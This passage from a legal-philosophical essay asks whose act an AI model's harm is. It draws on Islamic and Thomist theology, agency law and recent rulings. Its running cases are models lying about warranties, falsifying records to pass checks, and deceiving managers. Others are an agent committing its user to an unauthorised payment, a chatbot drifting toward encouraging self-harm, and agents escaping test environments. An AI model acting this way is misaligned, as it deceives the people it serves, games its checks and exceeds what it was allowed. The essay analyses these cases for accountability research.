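The school also had a theory of an act's later effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in Arabic and Islamic Thought* gives the example of one person striking another, who falls into a coma. The striker produces the choice and the movement directly, and produces the coma by "generation" (*tawallud*), which means producing the thing that leads to it. Strictly speaking, God brings the coma into being unless something impedes it, but the coma still counts as one of the striker's effects.

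The Ash'arites, who opposed the Mu'tazilites, thought that this made human beings rival creators. They held that God creates every human act and that the person "acquires" it (*kasb*), which is enough to make it that person's act. *Kalām, Humans and AI* (2026), an article that applies these debates to AI, quotes the theologian al-Āmidī as holding that the power God creates in people has no real effect on what they do. Al-Ghazali belonged to this school, so Freddoso may go too far in reading him as allowing people an active power of choice. A third school, the Māturīdites, held that people are truly the agents of acts that God creates. Fakhr al-Dīn al-Rāzī, a later theologian, called the question "at once obscure and deep" and avoided the idea of acquisition.

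The Ash'arite idea of acquisition does not excuse a developer whose model lied about the warranty. The developer could say that its training produced the lie but that the model acquired it by telling it, which made the lie the model's. The Ash'arites could protect God this way because they believed that good and bad are whatever God declares them to be, so there was no standard by which God could be at fault. The Mu'tazilites judged God by the same standards as people, and objected that it is unjust to produce an act in someone else and then leave the other to answer for it alone. A company is subject to those standards, so the objection applies to it in full.

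The theory of generated effects helps address the delay between training and harm. A delay between an agent's act and its result does not, by itself, make the result someone else's. A person who hits someone may be at home in bed when the victim loses consciousness. Similarly, a harm could count as a company's act even if nobody there was doing anything when it occurred.

The theory cannot trace an act back through another person, because each person originates their own acts. If an insult provokes a man to kill, he is the source of the killing. Whether the theory can trace an act back through a model depends on whether the model originates acts too. The Mu'tazilite judge 'Abd al-Jabbār, who wrote around the year 1000, required a responsible agent to be living, capable, knowing and willing, and *Kalām, Humans and AI* concludes that present AI systems do not qualify as agents. If so, somebody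 else must have generated everything a model does. Yet the theory gives no clear way to choose among the developer, the deployer and the user, all of whom did something that led to the output. The coma example also does not depend on whether the striker expected the coma. Without some further condition, the deception in the surprise case would belong to its careful developer, just as the lie in the sales case belongs to a dishonest one.

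### A borrowed intellect and a will of its own

David Danks and Mike Kirby, professors of philosophy and computing, tried to apply medieval theology to AI more directly in a 2024 article, which the National Catholic Reporter carried as *Medieval theology has an old take on a new problem*. They begin with the medieval distinction between intellect and will. On a rainy day, a person uses her intellect to judge that she should take an umbrella, and her will to choose the red one over the blue one. If her intellect leaves only one possible action, she could not have done otherwise and is not responsible. The more options it leaves open, the more responsible she is.

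Danks and Kirby suggest that developers provide an AI system's "intellect" by choosing how it learns and what responses it can give. Within those limits, the system seems to have a "will" that selects a response. They apply this to an empty self-driving taxi that hits a pedestrian in a crosswalk. If the developer wrote down how the taxi should behave around crosswalks, the behaviour came from the "intellect", and the developer is responsible. If the crosswalk had unusual markings, or the taxi had learned something the developer did not intend, the behaviour came mainly from the "will", and the taxi is responsible. Danks and Kirby disagree with each other about what should follow, for instance whether the taxi company would be liable.

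The division is attractive because it lets responsibility vary with how much the developer settled in advance, but it wrongly treats selection as the model's own contribution. Training shapes selection at least as much as it shapes the range of possible responses, so if the "will" is whatever selects among the options, the developer has trained it. A language model could give either a true or a false answer about a warranty, and rewards determine which it tends to give. In the umbrella example, the developer can reward red ones until the model hardly ever takes a blue one.

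The verdict on the taxi would also excuse developers too often. Hardly anyone writes explicit rules for what a modern language model should say, so nearly all its conduct would come from its "will". In the sales case, the developer rewarded deception in general but wrote no rule about warranties, so the lie would be the model's responsibility. The verdict is also in tension with the rest of the article, where Danks and Kirby describe these systems as essentially deterministic and find it odd to judge a machine that had no choice. Strange paint on the road makes the taxi harder to predict, but does not give it a choice that it lacked on an ordinary street.

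Aquinas would not have accepted the division either. He believed that God causes the acts of the will as well as the faculty itself, so he could not have cleared God of blame by limiting God's contribution to the intellect. This is why he needed the analogy of the crooked leg.

### What a developer can borrow from God's defence

Aquinas wanted to show that God is not the author of sin, and some of his arguments depend on premises about God that are false of any company.

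The comparison with developers fails most clearly in the example of the limp, which clears the moving power because something else made the leg crooked. If a surgeon had set the bone badly, we would trace the limp to the surgeon, and a developer that trained a model into a bad habit is in the surgeon's position. Aquinas could reply that God made a will that was able to fail, and that the failure was the will's own. A developer cannot say this so easily, because a model's tendencies come only from its training and whatever deployers and users add. The argument is more useful to a deployer that had no reason to suspect the model was dishonest, since that deployer supplied the movement but not the defect.

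A passage in *The Cause of Evil* also counts against developers. Aquinas says that fire destroys what it spreads to, although it aims only at producing more fire. He thinks God causes decay in nature in roughly this way, as a by-product of the good order of the universe. So he accepts that an agent can cause a bad result it never aimed at, and sin is the only such result he says God does not cause. On his account, a developer that rewards passing tests and gets cheating as a by-product is a cause of the cheating.

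The servant survives, with one clarification. By acting within an order, Aquinas means heading towards the end that the first cause has set, and an explicit command is only one way of setting it. A company may publish a policy against deception while its rewards favour deception. What counts is the direction in which the training pushed the model, and a model that follows its rewards is not a disobedient servant, whatever the policy was. (Modern employers often have to pay for what disobedient employees do, but that is a rule about liability.)

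The pilot example does the least to excuse developers. God is excused for not steering because every evil he permits serves some good in a perfect plan, but a company that skips a test may only have been trying to meet a release date. Developers are also often able to steer, since they can retrain a model before release and withdraw it afterwards if it runs on their own servers. It is harder to say when they have a duty to do so. Aquinas does not explain where a pilot's duty comes from, because everyone knows what a pilot's job is. Nobody has yet defined a developer's job in the same detail, so Aquinas's rule cannot be applied until law or professional practice establishes what a developer owes the people its model deals with.

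Developers have one excuse that God lacks, which is ignorance. In Freddoso's account of the traditional doctrine of providence, God either intends or knowingly permits everything that happens. Trained models do many things that their developers neither intend nor knowingly permit, because the developers don't foresee them. Durandus's condition about ignorance can therefore excuse developers, provided that reasonable effort would not have revealed what the model would do.

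The central idea of concurrence, that a single act comes wholly from two agents, does not carry over. It depends on God's acting at a different level from creatures, whereas a company and its software are both ordinary parts of the world. But concurrentists also traced different features of one act to different causes, and that method is useful here. The assistant told a customer that the warranty covered water damage. It mentioned water damage because the customer had asked about water, and it could write fluently because of its pretraining. Its answer was false because the developer had rewarded misleading answers. The falsity makes the act a wrong, so anyone asking whose wrong it was should look first for the source of the falsity.

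### The four cases again

In the sales case, the developer inclined the model towards misleading people, which is Aquinas's direct way of causing another's sin. The lie fell within the order that the rewards had set. Durandus's conditions also hold, since the defect came from the developer's choices, and the developer could have rewarded honesty and knew what it was doing. The lie is therefore the developer's act. The model is also a real cause of the lie, as the flame is a real cause of the burning, but that does not excuse the developer.

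The model in the shortcut case did what its training had favoured, so the developer can't call it a disobedient servant, even though it never wanted cheating. The developer could have learned from published work that its training would favour cheating, and it was able to change the reward. If it was selling the model for work in which customers would rely on the results, it was surely also obliged to change the reward, or at least to warn them. The false entries therefore trace back to the developer, both as a by-product of what it rewarded and as the result of its failure to steer the model. The damage to the customer's records is the developer's act, but the falsifying is not, because the developer was not aiming at it. This is much the same verdict as under the criminal-law doctrines.

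The model in the surprise case is like the disobedient servant, since its training had pushed it away from deception. A limp can be blamed on the leg rather than on the power that moves it, but the developer has no such defense, because the weakness was in the weights and had most likely come from the developer's own training. The developer is excused instead by ignorance, because it searched carefully and reasonable effort could not have revealed the weakness. The deception is therefore not the developer's act, though the developer remains a remote cause of it. Someone who holds an unrestricted theory of generated effects will disagree, and will have to accept that care makes no difference to whose act it is.

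In the retraining case, the debt-collection firm bent the leg. The original developer gave the model its general command of language, which could equally have produced a polite reminder, and this is close to Molina's indifferent contribution. The threat of arrest is again the firm's act if the firm wanted threats. Because the original developer has already published the weights, it cannot withhold its contribution as God did in the furnace. If the firm had retrained the model on the developer's own servers, the developer could have refused to run the new version, and might well have been obliged to if it knew what was in the transcripts. With published weights, its last chance to influence the outcome was the decision to publish. Whether it was obliged to hold the weights back depends on what it could foresee at the time.

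## What agency law attributes to a principal

Aquinas would not ascribe a disobedient servant's act to the master, but a modern court may still make the master pay for it. Many of the relevant rules belong to agency law, which covers people who act for others, such as estate agents, company directors, shop assistants and lawyers. It is therefore a natural place to look for rules about software that acts for others.

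The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of American common law called Restatements. They are not statutes, but courts often follow them. Its *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) defines agency in section 1.01 as a relationship between a principal and an agent. The principal must show, by words or conduct, that they are willing to have the agent act for them and under their direction, and the agent must agree. A friend you send to buy a suit is your agent if she agrees to follow your instructions, but a shopkeeper who sells you one is not. The relationship is also fiduciary, so your friend must put your interests before her own while she does the job.

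Here, "legal agent" means someone in the relationship that the Restatement defines. A model that uses tools and works through tasks, which engineers call an AI agent, is not automatically a legal agent.

A legal agent's conduct can have consequences for the principal through actual authority, ratification, apparent authority, vicarious liability, or the principal's own negligence. The principal may have to pay under any of these, but not all of them treat the agent's act as the principal's own.

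### Acts that count as the principal's own

An agent has actual authority to do something if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it done. Instructions seldom cover every detail. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) imagine an assistant who must get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The employer does not say how, and the assistant picks a $150 courier over others that charge $100 and $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had implied authority to do this, because a reasonable person in that position could have believed the employer would accept the cost.

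A contract that an agent makes with actual authority is the principal's contract. If the other side knows who the principal is, the agent is normally not a party to it. This is close to the proxy agency that Ludwig and Garcia-Godinez describe, but courts do not share Garcia-Godinez's view that nobody can authorise a wrong. The Restatement, as quoted in Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026), makes a principal liable for an agent's wrongful conduct "within the scope of the agent's actual authority or ratified by the principal." A landlord who tells his agent to break a tenant's windows cannot defend himself by saying that he had no right to give the order. Lawyers call his liability direct because he is answering for his own wrong.

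A principal ratifies an act by adopting it afterwards. Suppose a gallery assistant sells a painting she was told to keep, and the owner finds out what happened but banks the cheque anyway. The law then treats the sale as if he had authorised it from the start, and he cannot later demand the painting back. Ratification requires that he know the important facts, and he cannot adopt only the profitable half of the deal. Desai and Riedl mention a businessman who honoured the wrong prices his customer-service software sometimes quoted. If a human assistant had made the error, honouring the quotes would probably have been ratification.

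Attribution by ratification is partly a legal convention. If a gallery owner approves on Thursday a sale made without his authority on Monday, the law treats the sale as his, even though he had no part in it at the time. But ratification may also be evidence of what someone wanted all along. If a company finds in its logs that its model has been lying to customers, and it keeps the money and goes on using the model, it will struggle to argue that the lies were against its wishes.

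Apparent authority protects outsiders who deal with an agent. A hotel, for example, puts a clerk at its reception desk and privately forbids her to offer discounts. She offers one, and the guest accepts. The hotel must honour the discount, because putting her at the desk led the guest to believe she could set prices. The promise is the hotel's in relation to the guest, but the hotel can still discipline the clerk for disobeying its orders.

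*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts a New York Times report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. A human assistant could hardly have believed that the request covered such a sum, and so would have lacked actual authority. Apparent authority would depend on what Heyneman himself had done to suggest that the assistant could commit him to the deal, because the assistant's own assurances would not be enough. Heyneman said he could not pay for the sponsorship, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

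### Paying for a disobedient employee

Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for an employee's act without treating the act as the employer's own. H2O's casebook chapter *Vicarious Liability* explains that it rests on the defendant's relationship with the person who caused the injury, whereas other defendants are liable because they breached a duty themselves. The employee remains liable too. English and Australian judges once argued over whether the law attributes the employee's act to the employer or only the liability for it, and the second view has largely prevailed.

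An employer is liable only for wrongs an employee commits within the scope of employment. According to vLex's *Section 24 Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2008), section 7.07 of the Restatement replaced several overlapping older rules with a simpler test of whether the employee was doing assigned work or was otherwise subject to the employer's control. An employee acts outside the scope of employment when pursuing an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve the employer.

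An employer can be liable for an act it has forbidden. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company*, an English case of 1862, a driver pulled his omnibus across the road to obstruct a rival's and caused a collision. The company had given its drivers a card telling them not to race or obstruct other omnibuses. Most of the judges still held the company liable, because the man was doing the driving it employed him to do, although in a way it had prohibited. If the card had been a defence, any employer could have escaped liability by printing one. The result would have been different if the driver had acted purely out of private spite.

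Aquinas wanted to know whose act it was when a servant disobeyed, while the judges had to decide who should compensate the owner of the other omnibus. The company may have had to pay for an act that was only the driver's. But if it had also paid its drivers a bonus for every passenger they took from a rival, one might fairly say that it had set the driver to do what he did. Anyone who wants to attribute the obstruction to the company needs evidence of that kind, even though the judges could make the company pay without it.

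In *A Theory of Agency Law*, Dalley justifies making principals pay on the ground that someone who chooses to do business through an agent gets the benefits of that choice and should also bear its costs. This is a good reason to make a company pay for harm done by a model it uses. It is no reason to think the company did the harm, since it applies equally to companies that chose carefully and were unlucky.

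### Frolics, detours and motives

An English judge, Baron Parke, said in 1834 that a master was not liable if his servant was "on a frolic of his own". Lawyers still distinguish a frolic from a detour. A delivery driver who goes two streets out of his way for a coffee is on a detour, and his employer will usually have to pay if he hits someone. If he takes the van to the seaside for the weekend, he is on a frolic, and his employer is no longer vicariously liable.

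American courts mostly look at motive to decide whether an employee's misconduct falls within the scope of employment. Under the motive test, as Geistfeld (2024) describes it, misconduct is outside the scope if the employee's reasons were wholly personal. Geistfeld objects that people who are sexually assaulted at work almost never recover from the employer, even if the job created the conditions for the assault. A federal appeals court took another approach in *Bushey* (1968). A drunken sailor returning to his ship in a dry dock turned wheels on the dock wall and let in water, and the ship slid off its supports. He was serving nobody's interests, but the court held his employer, the United States government, liable because damage of this kind was a risk characteristic of its activity.

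The motive test works badly for models. Cheong, Hua and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that conduct usually falls outside the scope of employment because of drunkenness, fatigue or personal motives, none of which AI agents have. They conclude that the test does not carry over to AI agents. If a court applied it anyway, it might never find a purely personal motive, so whoever used the model would be liable for everything the model did on the job, which is stricter than the rule for human employees. The approach in *Bushey* suits models better. A court could ask whether one should expect that kind of harm from using such a model for such work, without deciding whether the model had motives.

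People who hire an independent contractor, who decides how to do the work, are generally not vicariously liable for the contractor's wrongs. If this rule applied to models, users would be less liable the more freedom they gave the model. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Matthew Oliver's objection that operators "could avoid liability by failing to control the AI programs they operate."

### The employer's own carelessness

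Section 7.05 of the Restatement also makes a principal liable for harm caused by its own negligence in selecting, training, retaining, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent. A casebook on H2O, a library of free legal textbooks, gives the example of an employer who hires a pizza driver knowing that he always drives blindfolded. The employer is liable for any car the driver hits.

Here, as under actual authority, the employer is liable for its own wrong, but the wrong is different. The employer sent out a driver it knew to be dangerous, and the driving was still the driver's act. The claim therefore does not depend on the scope of employment. If a security firm gives keys to a guard with a known record of violence, and he uses them to attack a tenant on his day off, the firm may still be liable. The harm must have been foreseeable, since otherwise the firm was not careless in hiring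 him.

For AI developers, this is the most promising part of agency law, because it concerns how someone prepared an agent for the work. Kolt suggests a comparable rule for companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents, but doubts whether it should still require foreseeability, because these systems are hard to predict. Dropping that requirement would help victims, but it would also make careful developers pay as well as careless ones, so a verdict against a developer would no longer be evidence that it had done anything wrong.

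"Training" means something different for an employee than for a model. An employer trains a driver by showing him the route and explaining the rules, which he can understand and still ignore. A developer's training produces the model's tendencies themselves.

### Could a model be a legal agent?

Computer programs are usually not considered agents in law. A comment in the Restatement, quoted by Kolt, says that a program cannot be a principal or an agent, and that at present "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." In a textbook, Kleinberger (2011) likewise denies that a machine or program can be an agent, even if it serves as an intermediary. The main reason, according to Desai and Riedl, is that agency requires consent from both sides and software cannot consent. They add that the law disciplines legal agents with lawsuits and lost pay, penalties a program is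 not aware of.

The comment's wording favours developers. If a program is an instrument of whoever uses it, its conduct counts as the user's and not the developer's. That was reasonable for a spreadsheet, whose user decided what it did, but it is less so for a model that makes most of the decisions itself, based on tendencies its developer gave it.

Scholars disagree about whether the rule should stand, as Kolt's survey of the literature shows. Matthew Scherer argues that agency law was always meant for intermediaries with intelligence and discretion, some of whom depart from their instructions. Samir Chopra and Laurence White would apply agency law more readily to more autonomous systems. Anthony Bellia thinks that a relationship with a "bot" would be unrecognisable as one of principal and agent. Simon Chesterman objects that agency law stops being useful where it is most needed. A principal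 is not liable for acts beyond an agent's authority, and the law assumes that the agent will be liable for them, but a model cannot be.

The same difficulty affects vicarious liability. If a model can't commit a legal wrong, there is nothing for its user to be vicariously liable for. Courts could get round this by asking whether the conduct would have been wrongful if a human employee had done it. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin similarly argue that nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they used an AI agent in place of a person. That seems right, but a court that adopted this approach would be imagining a human wrongdoer to decide who pays, without finding that the model itself had done wrong.

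### Slaves and animals

Roman law long dealt with intermediaries who could bargain and plan but had no legal personality, because it classed enslaved people as property. They were people, and the law did them a great wrong by denying it. The comparison with trained models is useful only for the legal technique.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, describe how the technique worked for business dealings. If a slave made a contract on the master's direct orders, the master was liable for the full amount. If the slave was managing a *peculium*, a fund the master had set aside for the purpose, the master was liable only up to the fund's value. Neither rule required the slave's consent. So the argument from consent shows that a model cannot be a legal agent as the Restatement defines one, but not that the law cannot bind people to deals a model makes for them.

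Under Roman law, when a slave committed a wrong such as theft or damage, the master could either pay the damages or surrender the slave to the victim. A master who had known of the wrong and could have prevented it lost this choice and had to pay in full. Liability also followed the slave, so someone who bought a slave after a theft could be liable for it, though the Romans did not think the buyer had stolen anything.

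The option of surrender would be useless against an AI company, which could hand over one copy of a model and keep the rest. The exception for masters who knew is more useful. It makes a party's liability depend on what it knew and could have stopped, and a court can apply it without deciding whether the intermediary was a person or a thing.

Animals are a closer legal match, since a dog cannot consent to a contract or owe damages. As Mukherjee and Chang note, the victim sues the owner or keeper. Under the usual American rule, someone who keeps a wild animal is liable for the kind of harm that makes such animals dangerous, however careful the keeper was. A dog's owner is strictly liable in this way only if the owner had reason to know that the dog was unusually dangerous. In both situations, the owner is liable for what the animal did. The dog does the same thing when its owner sets it on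 a visitor, but the owner's purpose makes the attack the owner's own act, and the law treats it as battery, just as if the owner had used a stick.

### Who is the principal?

A model commonly gets its tasks from a user or deployer and acts on that party's behalf. In agency law that party is the principal, and the developer is an outsider. People who compare a model to an employee often take the developer to be the employer, which is accurate when the developer runs its own model for its own business.

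The developer then looks rather like a college that trained a bookkeeper, which would not be vicariously liable if he falsified his employer's accounts. But unlike a college, the developer forms the model's whole character and can change it overnight everywhere the model is used. Agency law has no established role for a party with so much influence over someone else's agent, and much of the recent debate is about how to address this gap.

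Kolt uses agency law as a guide to the problems that AI agents create, and explicitly does not argue that it applies to them directly. An agent usually knows more than its principal, has to interpret vague instructions, and may serve somebody else's interests. For instance, an instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website doesn't specify what the model may sell, to whom or how. To decide who should be liable, Kolt would look at which parties could have prevented the harm and which have the resources to repair it. These are sensible criteria for distributing costs, but a wealthy company could meet the second even if it had nothing to do with the act.

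*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) focuses on loyalty. A user asks a shopping agent for an item under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys the $450 one because the company that supplies the agent has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. Desai and Riedl's later article treats agency law as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet", which engineers can satisfy by other means, such as restricting what a program can do on a seller's website. Neither article's argument depends on a model being a legal agent.

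Cheong and colleagues think the comparison with agency law is fundamentally flawed. Agency law deals with a principal and an agent, whereas several parties shape what a model does: the company that trains it, the company that runs it, the developer of the surrounding software, and the user. The user often cannot see, let alone change, what the others have done. They cite a test of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship.

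Having many controllers does not by itself rule out applying agency law to a model. As Kolt explains, the Restatement has rules for agents with several principals and for agents who appoint agents of their own. Cheong and colleagues make a better argument against using agency law, which is that the provider "constitutes the agent's reasoning" through training and does not merely instruct it from outside. An employer or a bribing rival can only give a human agent reasons to do something, and the agent then decides, whereas training affects how a model weighs any reason it is given. That makes agency law a poor fit, but if anything, a party that forms an agent's reasoning has a closer connection with what the agent does than a principal who only gives it orders.

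Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, describes developers as "shadow principals", whose influence on a model is persistent and extensive but also hidden and incomplete, even while the model purports to act for its user. Lee argues that existing agency law cannot deal with such a party and should be adapted to do so. The label fits a shopping agent when a company steers the purchase for its own benefit while the user believes the agent is working for her. It fits less well when a developer trained the model honestly and has no further interest in the transaction. Influence over someone's reasoning is not enough to make a person their principal, since parents have that influence over their children without being their principals. For the developer to be a principal, the model would have to be serving the developer's ends in the act itself.

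### Drift as a frolic

Yao applies the old rule about frolics to models that pursue a goal nobody gave them without checking with their user. Yao calls this autonomous drift, and the main example comes from lawsuits over companion chatbots, in which a chatbot gradually moves towards encouraging a vulnerable user to harm himself. Under Yao's proposal, the user is not liable for this "computational frolic", just as an employer would not be liable for an employee's frolic. The developer is strictly liable for a defective design, because it built a system that could drift without any mechanism to stop it.

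To decide whether a model has drifted, a court would examine the log of its actions. If a series of steps connects the harmful act to the user's goal, the model only used an unauthorised means. Yao thinks the Davos sponsorship was such a case, since paying for a sponsorship is a way to get into the event. If no steps connect them, the model has substituted a goal of its own, and the rule about frolics applies.

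The proposal does not make users pay for conduct they could neither want nor control. But the comparison with an employee's frolic explains only why the user is not liable. When an employee goes on a frolic, the employee has to pay instead of the employer. A model cannot pay, so Yao has to bring in the developer through product liability, a different body of law that would apply whether or not the drift was called a frolic. The word also suggests that the model was acting for its own purposes, which may be untrue. If training rewarded a chatbot for keeping people talking, and it kept a distressed man talking by agreeing with everything he said, it departed from his goals but did what its developer had rewarded. Its conduct was a frolic from the user's point of view, but it may not even have been a detour from what the developer trained it to do.

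### Who would answer in the four cases

In the sales case, the developer runs the assistant for its own business, so it is in the principal's position. A human salesman whose employer paid him more for misleading customers would have good reason to believe that the employer wanted this. He would have actual authority, and the deception would be the employer's own wrong. The comparison is imperfect because a model does not read and interpret a training reward as a message. But if the model is only an instrument, the developer used it to mislead people, so the lie about the warranty is still the developer's act. The customer could also invoke apparent authority, since a shop that lets an assistant answer questions about its products invites people to rely on the answers.

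Agency law fits the shortcut case less well. The customer using the model is both the principal and the first victim. The customer never authorised false entries, but keeping the records was the assigned work, so a human bookkeeper who falsified them to make the totals agree would probably be within the scope of employment. If a bank lent money on the strength of those accounts, the customer might have to compensate the bank and would then want to recover the loss from the developer. Section 7.05 does not apply, because the developer is not the principal, but the ordinary law of negligence can cover the same carelessness, since the developer used its reward despite the published warnings. The developer would then be liable for its own poor training, but agency law does not make the falsification its act.

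In the surprise case, the warehouse company is the principal. The model was doing its job of handling orders, so a court that treated it like an employee could make the company pay for the harm from the contaminated goods, even though the company did nothing wrong. The developer selected and tested with care, so it was not negligent. Under Yao's proposal, the developer might still be strictly liable, depending on whether telling both managers what they wanted to hear was a bad way of handling their orders or a new goal of the model's own. It may not be possible to tell which from the log. Either way, a court applying agency law could make someone pay for the deception without attributing it to either company.

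The debt-collection firm is the principal in the retraining case, and it also trained the version that made the threat. If the firm wanted the model to make threats, they are the firm's own act, just as the lie is the developer's own act in the sales case. If it only wanted the model to be firm, it may still be liable for threats made in the course of collecting its debts, and a policy against threats would not protect it, just as the card did not protect the omnibus company. The original developer never agreed to have the model collect these debts on its behalf and has no control over how the firm uses the model, so it could be liable only for carelessness in publishing the weights.

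## The defence that the system acted on its own

In the autonomy defence, a company argues that it isn't liable for its model's conduct because the system acted on its own. Air Canada tried a version of it after the chatbot on its website misled a passenger, Jake Moffatt, in 2022. The chatbot told him that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and apply for the bereavement fare afterwards. Passengers had to apply before flying, so the airline refused the discount. It argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal member in British Columbia rejected this argument, writing that it made no difference whether the information "comes from a static page or a chatbot", and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

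This account comes from *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill to ban the defence. The committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with it. But few companies would now claim that their software is a separate legal person, and the defence has more plausible versions.

### What the plea can mean

"It acted on its own" can mean that the company did not intend what the system did, could not have foreseen it, or did not control the system at the time. Each claim is a defence under some legal rules but not others.

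A lack of intention defeats any charge that requires intention, such as fraud, burglary or murder through an innocent agent. It does not defeat a claim of negligence, because careless people seldom intend the harm they cause.

If the company could not have foreseen the harm, it has a good defence to a claim of negligence or a charge of recklessness. Unforeseeability is a much weaker defence to vicarious liability, which does not require the company to be at fault.

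A developer's lack of control over its system matters most where liability depends on a power to direct someone's work, as vicarious liability usually does. The developer can also cite it to argue that an independent cause came between its own conduct and the harm. Against a claim of negligence, the argument can help the claimant, because releasing a system that the developer could not control may itself be negligent.

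In the sales case, the developer cannot honestly make any of these claims, since it wanted and expected customers to be misled and was running the assistant itself. In the shortcut case, the developer did not intend the model to falsify accounts and was not running it when it did so, but had warning about the reward from published work. In the surprise case, the developer can truthfully say that it did not intend the deception and could not reasonably have discovered the model's tendency to deceive. In the retraining case, the original developer did not intend the threat and had lost control of the weights, though it may well have been able to foresee that somebody would retrain the model for harsh purposes.

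Once a company has proved whichever of these claims is true, saying that the system was autonomous usually adds nothing to its defence. The exception is the argument that the model's own choice intervened between the developer's conduct and the harm. If a model's choice could break the chain of causation, as the nurse's does when she knowingly gives the poison, a developer might escape liability for harm it had foreseen. A California Legislature analysis of the bill warned that a defendant might present an AI system's decision as an independent cause of the harm, which is a defence in tort law, the law of civil wrongs.

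### California's ban

California barred this defence by statute before any defendant had won with it. AB 316 became law on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, they may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

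The version that the Senate committee analysed contained little more than this prohibition. The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that courts might read it as excluding any evidence about an AI system, including evidence that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault. The committee thought this was a misreading. According to a later California Legislature analysis, senators still amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify its effect on defences and evidence. The enacted section expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other people.

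The ban therefore removes only the argument from intervening choice. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, reads the section this way, as rejecting the idea that an AI system's autonomy itself breaks the chain of causation. Another firm, Baker Botts, calls the ban "narrow but targeted". It leaves the claim about foresight intact, and plaintiffs must still prove every element of their case, including intention where that is required. One of the bill's own supporters, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, stressed that it would not make cases easier to prove.

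In the surprise case, a California court would not let the developer argue that the model deceived the managers on its own initiative. The developer could still present its test results and argue that no reasonable company could have foreseen the deception, which was always the better argument for a careful developer. The ban on the first argument has more effect on a developer like the one in the shortcut case, which had warning of the risk and might otherwise have tried to blame the model's "decision".

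### Whose words, and whose tool

In June 2026, a German court went further and treated the AI summaries that Google displays above its search results as the company's own statements. The security researcher Bruce Schneier reports in *AI and Liability* (2026) that Google argued users can check the answers themselves and generally know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both arguments. It held that the summaries are "above all an expression of Google's business activities", and that Google is liable for them.

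Schneier explains the decision through an old distinction between carriers and publishers. A telephone company isn't responsible for what its customers say, but a newspaper is responsible for what it prints because it chooses the words. Ordinary search results mostly direct readers to other people's pages, but an AI summary rewrites their contents, which is closer to what a newspaper does. The ruling could have large consequences if it stands. Schneier cites tests in which about 10% of the summaries contained mistakes, which would be about 16,000 faulty summaries a second at Google's search volume.

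Unlike the Californian ban, this ruling is real attribution, because the court decided whose statement it was. The summaries were Google's because Google presented them to the public as part of its service. A newspaper's article is likewise the newspaper's statement, even if a freelancer wrote it and no editor noticed the error. The same reasoning would cover one of Schneier's other examples, a restaurant review site that publishes AI summaries, even if the site had licensed its model from another company. Under the ruling, then, a statement belongs to whoever publishes it, regardless of who trained the model. The ruling has no obvious application to acts that are not statements, such as the break-in at Medicare, which OpenAI did not present to anyone as its own work.

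Schneier concludes more broadly that AI agents are agents of whoever deploys them and that the law should treat them that way. The main argument is that companies would have a reason to replace human employees with AI if they had to answer for the employees' mistakes but could blame the AI for its own. This is a strong argument for making deployers pay. American contract law is more cautious about attribution. Baker McKenzie explains that, under a federal statute from 2000, a contract made by an "electronic agent" can be valid provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The statute lets the courts decide when an action meets that condition.

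Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, rejects the autonomy defence more bluntly. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson told a Reuters event on 25 September 2026 that talking about AI agents as if they were people is an attempt to shield companies from liability. Ferguson argued that "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody would ask what to do about the tool. Reports the following week confirmed that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over agents that had got out of their test environments.

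Ferguson's example covers only the easy case, in which the tool does what somebody told it to do. Nobody told the agent to break into Medicare's portal, and nobody tells the model in any of the four cases to do the harmful thing. The comparison would extend to those cases only if training a tool to behave in a certain way counted as telling it to, and a reward is not an instruction. Ferguson's record suggests that he ties responsibility closely to instructions. As a commissioner, he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, a company whose writing tools included one that could generate consumer reviews (*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2024). By Zweifel-Keegan's summary, he objected to penalising a developer merely because other people could use a general-purpose tool to deceive. On that view, someone who asks for a fake review is responsible for it and the toolmaker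 is not. This is consistent with his 2026 remarks, but it does not settle who is responsible when an agent does harm that nobody asked for.

### Defective products

A court applying strict product liability does not have to decide whether an injury was the manufacturer's act. If the handle of a new kettle comes off and boiling water scalds someone, the court asks whether the kettle was defective and whether the defect caused the injury. The manufacturer's intentions are irrelevant, and the care it took is mostly irrelevant too.

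The European Union is about to apply this approach to AI. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products released from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that two companies liable for the same damage under the directive can be jointly and severally liable, so the victim can recover the full amount from either. They know of no American jurisdiction that has enacted strict liability for AI products. But American courts have begun to hear product liability claims over AI. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, described in UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, a court allowed such a claim against a chatbot's developer to proceed.

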